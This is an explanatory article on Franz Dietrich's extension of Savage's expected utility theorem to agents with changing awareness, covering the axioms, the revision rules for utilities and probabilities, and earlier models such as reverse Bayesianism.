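# Franz Dietrich on Savage's theorem and decision-making under changing awareness

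## Savage's theorem and the problem of limited awareness

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, extends subjective expected utility theory, the best-known theory of rational choice under uncertainty, to an agent whose awareness of what could happen changes. In this theory, which Leonard Savage set out in 1954, a rational agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a utility to each thing she could end up with, and she picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Savage treated the agent's list of possibilities as fixed. Dietrich lets the list change, and he proves that six conditions on preferences hold if and only if the agent maximises expected utility under every list and revises her utilities and probabilities by three rules. Franz Dietrich, a researcher at the Paris School of Economics and the CNRS, the French national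 research organisation, circulated a first working paper in May 2016. The final version, for the *Journal of Economic Theory*, dates from January 2018.

### Savage's framework

An outcome, in Savage's theory, is what the agent ends up with. A state is a way the world might be, which she does not control and is uncertain about, and a set of states is an event. An act is a function from states to outcomes, so it settles what she gets in each state. Her preferences rank the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates all this with a walk in uncertain weather:

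| Act | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella at home | soaked | dry, both hands free |
| Take the umbrella | dry, umbrella in hand | dry, umbrella in hand |
| Constant act | soaked | soaked |

Three outcomes and two states give 3² = 9 possible acts. Savage's agent has preferences over all nine, even the one in the last row, which would leave her soaked whatever the weather and which nobody could choose. Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.25 and assigns the three outcomes utilities of 10, 8 and 0, from best to worst. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5. Taking it has an expected utility of 8, so she takes it.

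Savage did not start from such numbers. He started from the preferences and looked for conditions under which numbers of this kind must exist. There are six:

- P1: The agent can compare any two acts, and her comparisons are transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: Her preference between two acts depends only on the states in which their outcomes differ.
- P3: She ranks outcomes the same way given any event, except events that are "null", meaning that what happens there never affects her preferences (in effect, she treats them as impossible).
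- P4: Which of two events she would rather stake a prize on does not depend on what the prize is.
- P5: There are at least two acts between which she is not indifferent.
- P6: If she strictly prefers act f to act g, then for any outcome x, however good or bad, she can cut the state space into finitely many events so small that putting x in place of the existing outcomes on any one of them, in f or in g, leaves her preference as it was.

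With finitely many outcomes, P1 to P6 hold exactly when there are an atomless probability measure P over events and a non-constant utility function u over outcomes such that she always prefers the act with the higher value of

U(f) = Σ u(x) · P(f yields x),

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. "Atomless" means that for any threshold above zero, however low, one can cut the state space into finitely many events whose probabilities all lie below it. The probability measure is unique. The utility function is unique up to positive affine rescaling: au + b serves as well as u for any constants a > 0 and b. Doubling the utilities of the stroll and adding 3, for instance, turns 7.5 and 8 into 18 and 19, and the umbrella still wins.

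In Savage's theorem, an agent's preferences alone determine a single probability measure. If she prefers a bet that pays a prize if it rains to one that pays the same prize if a coin lands heads, it is natural to conclude that she finds rain more likely. By P4, changing the prize would not reverse her preference. The first five postulates yield a ranking of events by likelihood, and P6 is needed to turn that ranking into numerical probabilities.

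### Why P6 needs infinitely many states

An agent who thinks rain is possible and wants a certain prize prefers a bet that pays the prize if it rains, and nothing otherwise, to getting nothing at all. By P6, she can divide the state space into events such that she still prefers the bet if the prize is removed on any one of them. She can't do this with only the two states in the table, because however she divides them, one event contains the rain state, and removing the prize there leaves a bet that never pays.

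So she has to split rain, say into rain with a coin landing heads and rain with the coin landing tails. The same test then applies to a bet on rain-and-heads, so she has to split that event too. After k tosses of a fair coin, rain is divided into 2ᵏ events, each with probability 0.25/2ᵏ, and each must be divisible again. The state space must therefore be infinite, whereas two outcomes are enough.

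Coin tosses are also the usual defence of P6, since anyone can imagine tossing a coin once more to get the events it requires. This defence seems fair for an idealised agent but much less so for a real one, since a person deciding whether to take an umbrella does not have an endless series of coin tosses in mind. An agent who satisfies Savage's postulates has already drawn infinitely many distinctions between states, nearly all of them useless to her, which makes her a poor model of someone who overlooks things. Dietrich therefore needs a weaker sixth axiom that an agent with finitely many states can satisfy.

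### Learning and conceiving

Limited awareness adds to the problem of infinite state spaces. An agent's awareness consists of the outcomes and states she conceives of at a given moment, not her knowledge of which state is actual. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, distinguish lacking information from lacking a conception. For example, a walker who can't tell whether it will rain lacks information, which a better forecast could provide. If she has never thought of hail, she lacks a conception of it, and a better forecast of rain won't give her one.

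The standard rule for learning is conditioning on evidence. When the agent learns that event E has occurred, her new probability for any event A is

P(A | E) = P(A ∩ E) / P(E).

Suppose she assigns probability 0.6 to a dry day, 0.3 to drizzle and 0.1 to a downpour, and then learns that it will not stay dry. The probability of drizzle rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and that of a downpour to 0.25, so their ratio is still three to one. Conditioning only removes states and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so it cannot give hail a positive probability. If hail is not in the state space, P assigns it no probability to update. If the modeller adds it with probability zero, then P(hail ∩ E) is zero for every event E, and so is the conditional probability of hail, whatever she learns.

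Savage's mathematics allows a model to include every possible state from the start. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the states may be all the logically possible ones, the ones a modeller recognises or the ones the agent herself recognises. But if the theory is supposed to describe the agent's reasoning, only the last reading looks right, because she can't weigh up states that have never occurred to her. The state space then has to change when she thinks of something new.

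### Kinds of limited awareness

Dietrich holds that an agent's awareness can be limited in her concept of states or her concept of outcomes. Either concept can fail to be exhaustive, by leaving possibilities out, or fail to be fine, by lumping distinct possibilities together. His example is a social planner deciding where to build a new nuclear power plant on an island. If she fails to foresee a tsunami, her concept of states is not exhaustive. It is not fine if she foresees a tsunami but doesn't distinguish between one from the east, west, north or south.

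The planner who has left tsunamis out sees no reason to pay for a sea wall. The planner with one undivided tsunami state sees a reason to pay for one, but cannot express that the east coast is safer in some tsunamis and the west coast in others, because an act assigns exactly one outcome to each state. The first planner needs an expansion, which adds a missing possibility, and the second needs a refinement, which splits a possibility already conceived.

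The planner's awareness of outcomes can be limited in the same two ways. The planner might never think of losing the island's fishing grounds, or might think of "an accident" without distinguishing a week's shutdown from a permanent evacuation. The earlier literature dealt almost exclusively with states, and Dietrich gives this as one reason why nobody had yet generalised Savage's theory to changing awareness.

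Unawareness also varies in depth. Radical unawareness is an inability in principle to imagine something, such as a flavour one has never tasted. Non-radical unawareness is a failure to consider something one could consider. It may be deliberate, as when a cook ignores a coin toss because it won't affect dinner, or an oversight, as when the cook forgets to ask how salty the dish will be. The planner's failure to consider a tsunami is most plausibly an oversight. Dietrich's formal model is the same for all these cases. Like two earlier models, it takes the agent's awareness as an input rather than inferring it from her choices.

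### Ahn and Ergin: probabilities that depend on the description

Ahn and Ergin (2007; final version 2010) begin *Framing Contingencies* with two insurance contracts. One lists a $500 deductible for surgery. The other lists a $500 deductible for a laminotomy (an operation on the spine) and a $500 deductible for other surgeries. The cover is identical, but a customer who had not thought of laminotomies might pay more for the second because the longer list makes surgery seem more likely.

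Their model keeps one underlying state space and describes it by different partitions, i.e., different ways of cutting it into non-overlapping events that together cover everything. The agent has a preference relation for each partition. She attaches a weight ν(E) to each event E, and when the description lists the events E₁, …, Eₙ she gives Eᵢ the probability

ν(Eᵢ) / (ν(E₁) + … + ν(Eₙ)).

The weights need not be additive, so the weight of an event can differ from the sum of the weights of its parts. Ahn and Ergin illustrate this with a mistake by the mathematician Jean d'Alembert. Asked for the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin, d'Alembert counted three cases (heads on the first toss, tails then heads, tails twice), treated them as equally likely and arrived at 2/3. Splitting "heads on the first toss" into its two cases gives four equally likely cases and the right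 answer, 3/4. In the model, every listed case has weight 1, so the probability of "heads on the first toss" rises from 1/3 to 2/4 when it is split. The other two cases fall from 1/3 to 1/4 each but stay equally likely. In general, the ratio of the probabilities of two listed events equals the ratio of their weights, whatever else is on the list. Dietrich's rule for probabilities has the same feature.

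There is decent evidence that people's judgments depend on how the possibilities are described, though not all of it concerns awareness. Ahn and Ergin cite an experiment by Fox and Clemen in which MBA students at Duke University estimated the salaries of recent graduates. Their estimates for Harvard Law School depended heavily on how finely the experimenters had divided the salary ranges, while their estimates for their own programme depended on it much less. This is what one would expect if the students had not thought of some possibilities until they saw them listed. But people's estimates of the chance that Sunday will be the hottest day of the week also depend on whether they consider the other days singly or as a block, even though they are presumably aware of every day.

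### Karni and Vierø: reverse Bayesianism

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model discovery instead of description. They observe that a Bayesian agent's universe can only shrink as she learns, whereas in history and in ordinary life it often grows. To let it grow, they build the states out of acts and outcomes (they say "consequences"). A state is a full record of what each available act would lead to. Two acts, f₁ and f₂, and two outcomes, c₁ and c₂, give 2² = 4 states:

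| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | c₁ | c₂ | c₁ | c₂ |
| f₂ | c₁ | c₁ | c₂ | c₂ |

The state space can now grow in two ways. If the agent discovers a third outcome, as Columbus did when he reached a continent he had not considered a possible result of his voyage, there are 3² = 9 states, the four old ones and five new ones. If she discovers a third act, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two according to what the new act would yield. Karni and Vierø's example of a new act is the artificial nuclear chain reaction, a new way of producing two known outcomes, electricity and explosions. They also treat a third kind of discovery, in which the agent finds that a known act can lead to a known outcome after all. This gives positive probability to some existing states that had none, without adding new ones.

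Write p for the agent's probabilities before the discovery and p̂ for those after it. When she discovers an outcome, then for any two old states s and t that she had thought possible,

p̂(s) / p̂(t) = p(s) / p(t).

When she discovers an act, s and t are no longer single states. Let E(s) be the event that corresponds to s, i.e., the set of new states that agree with s about all the old acts. Then

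p̂(E(s)) / p̂(E(t)) = p(s) / p(t).

Both formulas follow reverse Bayesianism, the rule that growing awareness leaves the relative likelihoods of previously conceived events unchanged. Suppose an agent gives four states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then discovers a new outcome and gives the five new states a total probability of 0.2. The probabilities of the old states must then fall to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. The rule gets its name because conditioning on the old state space would restore her original probabilities, for example 0.32/0.8 = 0.4 for s₁.

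The figure of 0.2 was arbitrary. The rule leaves open how much probability the new states receive, and Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory is just as silent about where the agent's first probabilities come from. (Whether she ought to keep the old ratios at all is a matter of dispute, which a later section takes up.)

A new act leaves less room for probabilities to change. The events E(s) together fill the new state space, so if the ratios of their probabilities stay the same, the probabilities do too. E(s₁) still has probability 0.4, however the agent divides it between its two halves. The two models differ here, because in Ahn and Ergin's model the split itself can make an event more likely, as it did with "heads at once".

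### What the earlier models hold fixed

| | Ahn and Ergin | Karni and Vierø | Dietrich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement of states | yes | yes, through new acts | yes |
| Expansion of states | no | yes, through new outcomes | yes |
| Refinement of outcomes | no | no | yes |
| Expansion of outcomes | no | yes | yes |
| Utilities of old outcomes | fixed | fixed | can change |
| Lotteries with given probabilities | built in | built in | not needed |
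| Agent's state space | finite | finite | finite or infinite |

The row on utilities is probably the most important. Karni and Vierø assume that the agent ranks lotteries over the old outcomes the same way before and after a discovery, so the utilities of those outcomes stay the same. Ahn and Ergin use a single utility function throughout. In both models, a change in awareness therefore affects the agent's beliefs but not her values, while in Dietrich's it can require her to revise both.

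Both earlier models let acts yield lotteries whose probabilities the modeller supplies, so some probabilities are given from the start. Savage assumed none, so a generalisation of his theorem cannot assume any either. It must also cover his own case, an agent with infinitely many states, which both earlier models exclude. Karni and Vierø also use different axioms for different kinds of discovery, whereas Dietrich uses one set for every change of awareness.

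## Dietrich's model of changing concepts and his six axioms

Savage gives the agent one set of outcomes, one set of states and one preference relation. Dietrich gives her a separate set of all three for each context, i.e., each situation in which she might have different concepts. The planner is in one context before someone mentions tsunamis to her and in another afterwards. In context i she has

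- a finite outcome space Xᵢ,
- a state space Sᵢ, finite or infinite, and
- a preference relation ≽ᵢ over every act she can conceive there, i.e., every function from Sᵢ to Xᵢ.

The family of triples (Xᵢ, Sᵢ, ≽ᵢ) is a variable Savage structure. With a single context, it is Savage's framework, except that Dietrich assumes a finite outcome space for simplicity.

To relate contexts to one another, he also assumes a set of objective states and a set of objective outcomes, which don't depend on the agent's concepts. They are the finest possibilities an outside observer would list. Each of the agent's own (subjective) states is a set of objective states that she treats as one possibility, and each of her outcomes is likewise a set of objective outcomes. Within a context, her states don't overlap. Her awareness of states is fine if each of them contains a single objective state, and exhaustive if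 together they include every objective state. The observer lists only possibilities that at least one context covers, so the model excludes any possibility that she never conceives in any context, even as part of a coarser one.

### One act in two contexts

Dietrich illustrates the model with a diagram of four objective states, four objective outcomes and one act that looks different in two contexts. The diagram has only letters, but the planner's island can supply a story. Suppose that if she builds on the east coast, a tsunami from the east would cause a short shutdown, and the plant would otherwise run normally. The two remaining objective outcomes are a permanent evacuation and the loss of the fishing grounds. Her concepts change between Monday and Friday:

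| Objective state | Objective outcome | How she sees it on Monday | How she sees it on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry year, no tsunami | normal running | no tsunami → normal running | no tsunami → no lasting damage |
| Wet year, no tsunami | normal running | no tsunami → normal running | no tsunami → no lasting damage |
| Tsunami from the east | short shutdown | eastern tsunami → accident | tsunami → no lasting damage |
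| Tsunami from the west | normal running | (not conceived) | tsunami → no lasting damage |

On Monday, "accident" covers both a shutdown and an evacuation, and she has not thought of the fishing grounds or of a tsunami from the west. On Friday she leaves nothing out, but her concepts are still coarse. "Lasting damage" covers an evacuation and the loss of the fishing grounds, and "no lasting damage" covers everything else. Building on the east coast changes from a gamble on Monday to a constant act on Friday.

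A second possible site is on the west coast, where only a tsunami from the west would cause a shutdown. On Monday this site seems to guarantee normal running, so she prefers it (assuming she would rather avoid an accident and thinks an eastern tsunami possible). On Friday both sites give her "no lasting damage" in every state, so they have become the same act and she can't prefer either, although nothing about the island or the sites has changed.

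### Which acts the agent can represent

The observer can describe acts that the agent can't. The agent can represent an objective act only if it leads to an outcome she covers in every objective state she covers, and objective states she lumps together lead to outcomes she lumps together. On Monday the planner can't represent an act that ruins the fishing grounds in dry years, because she has no outcome to assign to it. Nor can she represent one that causes a shutdown in wet years but not in dry ones, since "no tsunami" would have to lead both to an accident and to normal running. Four states and four outcomes allow 4⁴ = 256 objective acts. She can represent 60 of them on Monday and 64 on Friday, but on either day she sees those she can represent as only 2² = 4 different acts.

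Dietrich gives the example of an act that makes the agent rich if a coin lands heads and poor if it lands tails, and that might also make her sick in cold weather. If her states are heads and tails and her outcomes are rich and poor, she represents the act as a bet on the coin and leaves out the sickness. If she has the same outcomes but doesn't think of the coin, and so has only one state that covers everything, she can't represent the act, because one state can't lead to both rich and poor.

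The model makes no prediction about choices between acts that the agent can't represent. Dietrich suggests that this may not be much of a loss, because people may form their concepts to fit their options. For example, the agent thinks of the coin toss when, and because, one of her options depends on it. He calls an agent "adaptive" if she can always represent every option open to her. He thinks one can regard adaptiveness as a requirement of rationality, since forming concepts takes effort and the choices she actually faces should guide that effort. To predict the choices of an agent who isn't adaptive, one would have to assume either that she ignores the options she can't represent or that she mistakes them for other acts, and the second assumption would require a separate theory of such mistakes.

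An adaptive agent can still overlook something that matters to her decision. On Monday the planner can represent building on either coast, so she is adaptive for those two options even though a tsunami from the west has never occurred to her. The gambler who forgets about the cold weather is adaptive too. Dietrich treats her mistake as a separate kind of irrationality, in which outcomes are too coarse to capture something the agent would care about if she considered it.

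### What the model assumes about the agent's mind

The observer treats "an accident" as a set containing a shutdown and an evacuation, but the planner doesn't have to think of it that way. In Dietrich's example, someone can conceive of having close friends without any idea of the infinitely many objective outcomes that this covers.

The observer also decides what to count as the agent's awareness. The evidence could be how someone has framed the decision, the agent's own reports, common sense, or data about her brain. On a rival approach, her choices alone reveal what she is unaware of. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, describes his own earlier version of this approach, in which an agent is unaware of an event if both the event and its complement are null. An agent who merely gave the event probability zero would still care what happens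 in the complement. This test could never detect unawareness within one of Dietrich's contexts, because if an event and its complement were both null, the agent would be indifferent between all acts, which his fifth axiom rules out. In Dietrich's model, an event she is unaware of is missing from her state space.

Dietrich also defines preferences over the agent's own acts instead of the observer's. This matters little mathematically, because one can translate a preference between two subjective acts into a preference between any objective acts they represent. His reason is that people can only have preferences between things they can conceive.

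The view behind this is mentalism, which Dietrich and List defend in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016). Mentalists hold that the beliefs and preferences in economic theories are mental phenomena, as real as the electrons in physics. Behaviourists hold that talk of beliefs and preferences only redescribes behaviour, and some conclude that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. Dietrich and List reply that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, for example, but their theories are about how people lived. The two views differ on the planner's indifference on Friday. Someone who had carefully compared the two coasts and found them equally good would be just as indifferent, but a mentalist can add that this person has compared two options while the planner sees only one.

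### Independent concepts, and three axioms within a context

Before stating his axioms, Dietrich assumes that the agent's awareness of outcomes and her awareness of states do not constrain each other. If an outcome space occurs in one context and a state space in another, some context combines the two. This excludes someone who can conceive of being popular only when she also conceives of winning the lottery, and someone who draws fine distinctions between states only when her outcomes are coarse.

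I think this assumption is substantive, because people often discover a cause and its effects together. The planner may first think of losing the fishing grounds when she first thinks of a tsunami, but the assumption then requires her to have preferences in a context where she has thought of only one of them. Karni and Vierø's agent doesn't fit the assumption either, since a new outcome always brings her new states. The assumption lets Dietrich change one space at a time in his proofs while holding the other fixed.

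Axioms 1, 3 and 5 simply apply Savage's P1, P3 and P5 within each context. None of them connects one context with another.

### Axiom 2: the sure-thing principle across contexts

Dietrich's Axiom 2 extends Savage's sure-thing principle from single contexts to pairs of contexts. Suppose the agent conceives an event E in the same way in both contexts. Acts f and g belong to the first context and coincide outside E. Acts f′ and g′ belong to the second, match f and g respectively on E, and also coincide with each other outside E. The agent then weakly prefers f to g in the first context if and only if she weakly prefers f′ to g′ in the second.

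Suppose one bet pays £10 if it drizzles, another pays £10 if there is a downpour, and neither pays anything if it stays dry. An agent might have a single state for dry weather or distinguish many kinds of it. Under Axiom 2, her preference between the bets is the same either way, because neither pays anything in dry weather.

Dietrich splits the axiom into two parts. Axiom 2* is Savage's principle within a single context. If both bets now pay £5 in dry weather, her preference between them stays the same. Axiom 2**, the new part, applies when two acts yield the same single outcome in every state that she reconceives. If neither bet pays anything in dry weather, splitting dry weather into 17 states does not change her preference.

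Together, the two parts imply Axiom 2. Suppose both bets pay £5 in dry weather in the old context. The new context splits dry weather into 17 states, and both bets pay £1 in the first, £2 in the second and so on. Her preference between the bets stays the same when she replaces the £5 with £0 (by Axiom 2*), splits dry weather into the 17 states (by Axiom 2**) and puts in the 17 new payments (by Axiom 2* again).

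Axiom 2 covers additions as well as splits. If hail occurs to her for the first time and neither bet pays in hail, her preference doesn't change. But the axiom doesn't cover changes to states in which the acts differ. If she splits drizzle into light and heavy drizzle, she may come to think drizzle more likely and switch bets.

If two contexts have exactly the same outcomes and states, Axiom 2 requires the agent to have the same preferences in both. A change of mood or presentation can therefore affect her preferences only by changing her concepts.

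### Axiom 4: bets with different prizes

Axiom 4 applies to any two contexts with the same state space, even if their outcome spaces differ. If the agent would rather bet on event A than on event B in one context, she must also prefer to bet on A in the other, whatever the prizes are, as long as she prefers winning each bet to losing it. Axiom 4*, the local version, requires this consistency only between bets within the same context, as Savage did.

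On Monday the planner would rather have normal running depend on there being no tsunami than on one from the east. If she keeps Monday's states but acquires Friday's outcomes, then by Axiom 4 she would also rather have "no lasting damage" depend on there being no tsunami. Axiom 2 can't establish this, because Monday's and Friday's outcome spaces share no outcome, so there is no bet she could conceive with both.

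Dietrich calls Axiom 4 only "mildly global" and shows that the local version, Axiom 4*, is sometimes enough. Given Axioms 1, 2 and 6, Axiom 4* implies Axiom 4 if, for any two contexts, there are others with larger outcome spaces that share at least two outcomes between which the agent isn't indifferent. These shared outcomes can serve as common prizes.

With only one context, Axioms 2 and 2* both reduce to Savage's second postulate, and Axioms 4 and 4* both reduce to his fourth. Savage's theory therefore doesn't determine which versions are faithful to it, and Dietrich leaves the question open. Someone who regards consistency across contexts as a separate demand that Savage never made would favor the local versions. The case for the global versions is that a preference between two acts should depend only on what they yield where they differ, and a preference between two bets only on the events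 they are on.

An agent who satisfied only local versions of all six axioms would maximise expected utility in every context, but her probabilities and utilities could change in any way from one context to the next. Only the global versions link the contexts, and an agent who violates them can still satisfy everything that Savage asked of her at any one time.

### Axiom 6: states that the agent could refine

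Within a single context, Savage's P6 would force the agent to have infinitely many states. Dietrich asks instead for "refinable rather than (already) refined states". His axiom still requires events so small that changing the outcome on any one of them would not change her preference, but these events may belong to another context, in which she has split her present states further.

The walker's umbrella illustrates this. Taking it had an expected utility of 8, and leaving it at home had 7.5. Suppose she now also considers a roll of a fair die, and that she would get soaked (utility 0) despite her umbrella if the die showed a one. The umbrella's expected utility falls to 8 × 5/6 ≈ 6.67, so she would leave it at home, which means one roll is not enough. Two rolls give 36 events, and getting soaked on one of them lowers the expected utility only to 8 × 35/36 ≈ 7.78, so she still takes it. She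 also still takes it if leaving it at home would give her the best outcome on one of the 36 events, since this raises 7.5 to only about 7.57.

Dietrich's example is three rolls, which give 6³ = 216 events, each with a probability of less than half a percent. In the working paper, Dietrich remarks that many people rarely consider events with a probability below 1% but can if they need to. If two acts are closer in preference, more rolls may be needed. The agent never has to conceive of all these events at once, but a further refinement must always be available.

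Refinability alone is too weak. Suppose that in the refined context the walker preferred to leave the umbrella at home. We could then learn nothing about her original preference for taking it from the small changes she tolerated there. Dietrich therefore also requires the small events to come from a class of "risky" events, such as those about dice, coins or roulette wheels. The class must be an algebra, meaning that it contains the complement of any event in it and the union of any two. He imposes two conditions on this class.

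The class must be robust, meaning that the agent ranks acts that depend only on events in the class the same way in every context where she conceives those acts. For example, thinking of new possibilities doesn't change how she ranks a bet on a six against other such acts.

Each event in the class must also be incorporable. This means that whenever she can't represent the event, there is a context in which she has refined her states just enough to represent it and still ranks all the acts she could already conceive as she did before. For example, starting to think about a die shouldn't affect whether she takes the umbrella. "Tsunami from the east" may well fail this test, because once the planner divides tsunamis by direction, they may seem more likely to her, and she may change her mind about plans she was already comparing.

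Neither condition refers to probabilities. Dietrich assumes only that some class of events has the role in the agent's preferences that dice and coins would naturally have, not that the die is fair or that she believes it is. He also offers a version in which the modeller names the class in advance and three axioms replace Axiom 6: the class is robust, its events are incorporable, and it supplies small enough events. This makes each demand easier to judge separately. The modeller has to decide which events are risky but doesn't have to supply their probabilities.

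Dietrich concedes that someone who can refine her states using a die roll she is unaware of comes "dangerously close" to being unaware and aware at once. Strictly, Axiom 6 requires only that a suitable context exists, whether or not she could bring it about. If the axiom is read as requiring that ability, her unawareness of the die must be non-radical, but she can still be radically unaware of things she doesn't need for refining her states.

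## The theorem and its three rules for revising utilities and probabilities

The six axioms concern only preferences. Dietrich's main theorem connects them with utilities and probabilities. For each context i, take a non-constant utility function Uᵢ on the outcome space Xᵢ and a probability measure Pᵢ on the events in the state space Sᵢ. Together these functions form an expected-utility rationalization if, in every context i, the agent weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when f has at least as high a value of

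EUᵢ(f) = Σ Uᵢ(x) · Pᵢ(f yields x).

Theorem 1 states that an agent satisfies Axioms 1 to 6 if and only if her preferences have an expected-utility rationalization that obeys three rules:

- R1: For any contexts i and j, there are constants α > 0 and β such that Uᵢ(x) = αUⱼ(x) + β for every outcome x that she conceives in both.
- R2: For any contexts i and j, there is a constant k > 0 such that Pᵢ(A) = kPⱼ(A) for every event A that she conceives in both.
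- R3: Enough objective events have the same probability in every context. "Enough" means that, for any threshold above zero, one can divide the objective states into finitely many such events whose probabilities all lie at or below it.

Each Pᵢ is unique. Each Uᵢ is unique up to positive affine rescaling, and one can choose the scale separately in each context.

With only one context, R1 and R2 hold trivially, R3 reduces to Savage's requirement that the probability measure be atomless, and the theorem becomes Savage's own for finitely many outcomes. (*On rereading Savage* (2021) gives the version for any set of outcomes, which needs a seventh postulate and a bounded utility function.)

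With many contexts, each of the agent's state spaces may be finite, but there must be infinitely many objective states. If there were only 1,000, any division of them would contain at most 1,000 events, so at least one event would have a probability of 0.001 or more, and R3 would fail for any threshold below 0.001. There can be finitely or infinitely many objective outcomes.

It also follows that her probabilities depend only on which states she conceives. If two contexts have the same state space, R2 applies to the whole space, which has probability 1 in both contexts, so k must be 1. Likewise, her utilities depend only on which outcomes she conceives, apart from the choice of scale.

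### R1: utilities of preserved outcomes

R1 requires the agent to keep her preferences between gambles on outcomes that she still conceives in the same way. In an example adapted from Dietrich, an agent who breaks this rule has only a vague idea of sums of money. She thinks in intervals and uses their ranks as utilities. At first she conceives of three prizes, £0–10, £10–20 and £90–100, with utilities of 1, 2 and 3. She is therefore indifferent between £10–20 and a fair coin toss between the other two. Then she thinks of a fourth prize, £20–90, which gets a utility of 3 and raises the utility of £90–100 to 4. The coin toss is now worth 2.5, so she prefers it to £10–20, although neither option involves the new prize.

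No positive affine rescaling turns 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 2 and 4. To obey R1, she could keep the old utilities and give the new prize a utility of 2.6, or change the old utilities to 5, 7 and 9 and give the new prize 8.2. Both options represent the same preferences on different scales.

R1 is much weaker when only two outcomes are preserved. A positive affine rescaling can turn any pair of utilities into any other pair in the same order, so the agent only has to keep ranking the two outcomes as before.

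### R2: probabilities of preserved events

Suppose an agent gives dry weather a probability of 0.6 and rain 0.4. Then hail occurs to her, and she gives it 0.25. (R2 doesn't determine this figure.) The other two must share the remaining 0.75 in their old ratio:

| | Dry | Rain | Hail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.4 | not conceived |
| After | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Now take four objective states, a, b, c and d, and an agent who at first treats c and d as a single state, {c,d}. When she separates them, her probabilities may change like this:

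| | a | b | {c,d} as one state | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | not conceived | not conceived |
| After | 0.24 | 0.16 | not conceived | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The probabilities of a and b fall by a fifth, so their ratio is still three to two. But c and d now total 0.6, up from 0.5 when she treated them as one state. R2 allows this because the undivided state {c,d} is missing from her new state space, so it is not a preserved event. Under Karni and Vierø's rule for new acts, c and d would still have to total 0.5.

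R2 resembles a generalised form of reverse Bayesianism, described in *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), that keeps relative probabilities only for events in both the old and the new state space. The strength of such a rule depends on how much the two spaces share. If the planner with the nuclear plant moves from her Monday concepts to her Friday ones, she keeps one state, "no tsunami", and no outcomes. R1 therefore does not constrain her utilities, and R2 requires only that the probability of "no tsunami" not change from zero to positive or from positive to zero.

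That last restriction applies generally, so an event is null either in every context where she conceives it or in none. This rules out the discoveries in Karni and Vierø's model that give positive probability to an existing state whose probability was zero. Dietrich's framework can represent such a discovery only by leaving that state out of her state space beforehand and adding it afterwards.

### R3: enough stable probabilities

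R3 concerns objective events, which the agent may not be able to represent in every context. Contexts agree on a probability p for an objective event if she assigns it p in every context where she can represent it. For each context where she can't, there must be another in which she has refined her states just enough to represent the event, assigns it p and keeps all her existing probabilities.

Dietrich illustrates this with an infinite sequence of tosses of a fair coin. Each objective state is one complete sequence of heads and tails. In any context, the agent conceives only finitely many states, each of which depends on finitely many tosses. In one context, her states might be "heads first", "tails then heads" and "tails twice", with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In another, she might distinguish only whether the first and fourth tosses match. They match in two of the four possible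 combinations, so "match" has probability 1/2.

If she always gives these events their true probabilities, R3 holds. Ten tosses are enough to get events with probabilities below 0.001, since each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible results has a probability of 1/1,024. A lower threshold needs more tosses, but always a finite number.

The first of these state spaces is also d'Alembert's list of cases in Ahn and Ergin's example. An agent who, like him, always gave equal probabilities to the cases on her list would obey R2 but violate R3. "Heads first" would have a probability of 1/2 when the only other case was "tails first", and 1/3 when she split "tails first" in two. Splitting cases could also change the probability of every other event she thought possible but not certain, so none would have a stable probability.

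Dietrich interprets the stable probabilities as objective risk that the agent's preferences reveal. But these probabilities need not match the actual chances, because R3 requires only that they agree across contexts. An agent who gave heads a probability of 0.7 on each toss, whatever the other tosses, could obey R3 even if the coin were fair.

R3 also does not fix the agent's probabilities for anything else. Suppose the agent with states a, b and {c,d} also considers a fair coin that she regards as independent of them. The probability of "a and heads" is 0.15 before the refinement and 0.12 afterwards, while the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

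### From the axioms to the rules

To derive R1, Dietrich can compare two contexts with the same states but different outcomes, since he assumes that the two kinds of awareness don't constrain each other. By Axiom 2, the agent ranks any two acts the same way wherever she conceives both, so her preferences between acts that use only the shared outcomes are the same in both contexts. The two utility functions, restricted to those outcomes, therefore represent the same preferences, and by the uniqueness part of Savage's theorem, each is a positive affine rescaling of the other.

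For R2, he keeps the outcomes fixed and changes the states. Two bets on preserved events both lose in every state that the agent reconceives, so by Axiom 2 her preference between them stays the same. This shows that she ranks the preserved events in the same order of likelihood, but it does not yet show that the ratios of their probabilities stay the same. After she becomes aware of hail, for example, probabilities of 0.5 for dry weather and 0.25 for rain would also keep the old order.

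The small risky events in Axiom 6 ensure that the ratio of the probabilities stays the same. Suppose the agent also considers a fair die, independent of the weather. Before she thinks of hail, "dry weather and a roll of one to four" has a probability of 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.4, the same as rain, so she is indifferent between bets on the two. Neither bet wins if it hails, so she must stay indifferent once she is aware of hail. If her new probabilities for dry weather and rain were 0.5 and 0.25, the first bet would win with a probability of 1/3 and the second with 1/4. If they were 0.45 and 0.30, both bets would win with a probability of 0.30. A single die can't match every ratio exactly, but smaller and smaller risky events determine the ratio. Dietrich's proof uses a result by Niiniluoto and Wakker that only one probability measure can represent a sufficiently fine ranking of events.

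R3 comes mainly from Axiom 6. The agent ranks the risky events the same way in every context, and there are enough small ones for the ranking to determine their probabilities, so the probabilities must also be the same in every context.

Savage's theorem does not apply directly to a context with finitely many states, since P6 fails there. Dietrich therefore extends each preference relation to a larger one. The larger relation covers acts that use the agent's current outcomes and depend on her current states and on finitely many incorporable events, such as coin tosses. For any two such acts, some context refines her states just enough for her to conceive both, and the larger relation ranks them as she does in that context. Another refinement can't reverse the ranking, because a third that refines the first two would preserve the rankings from each.

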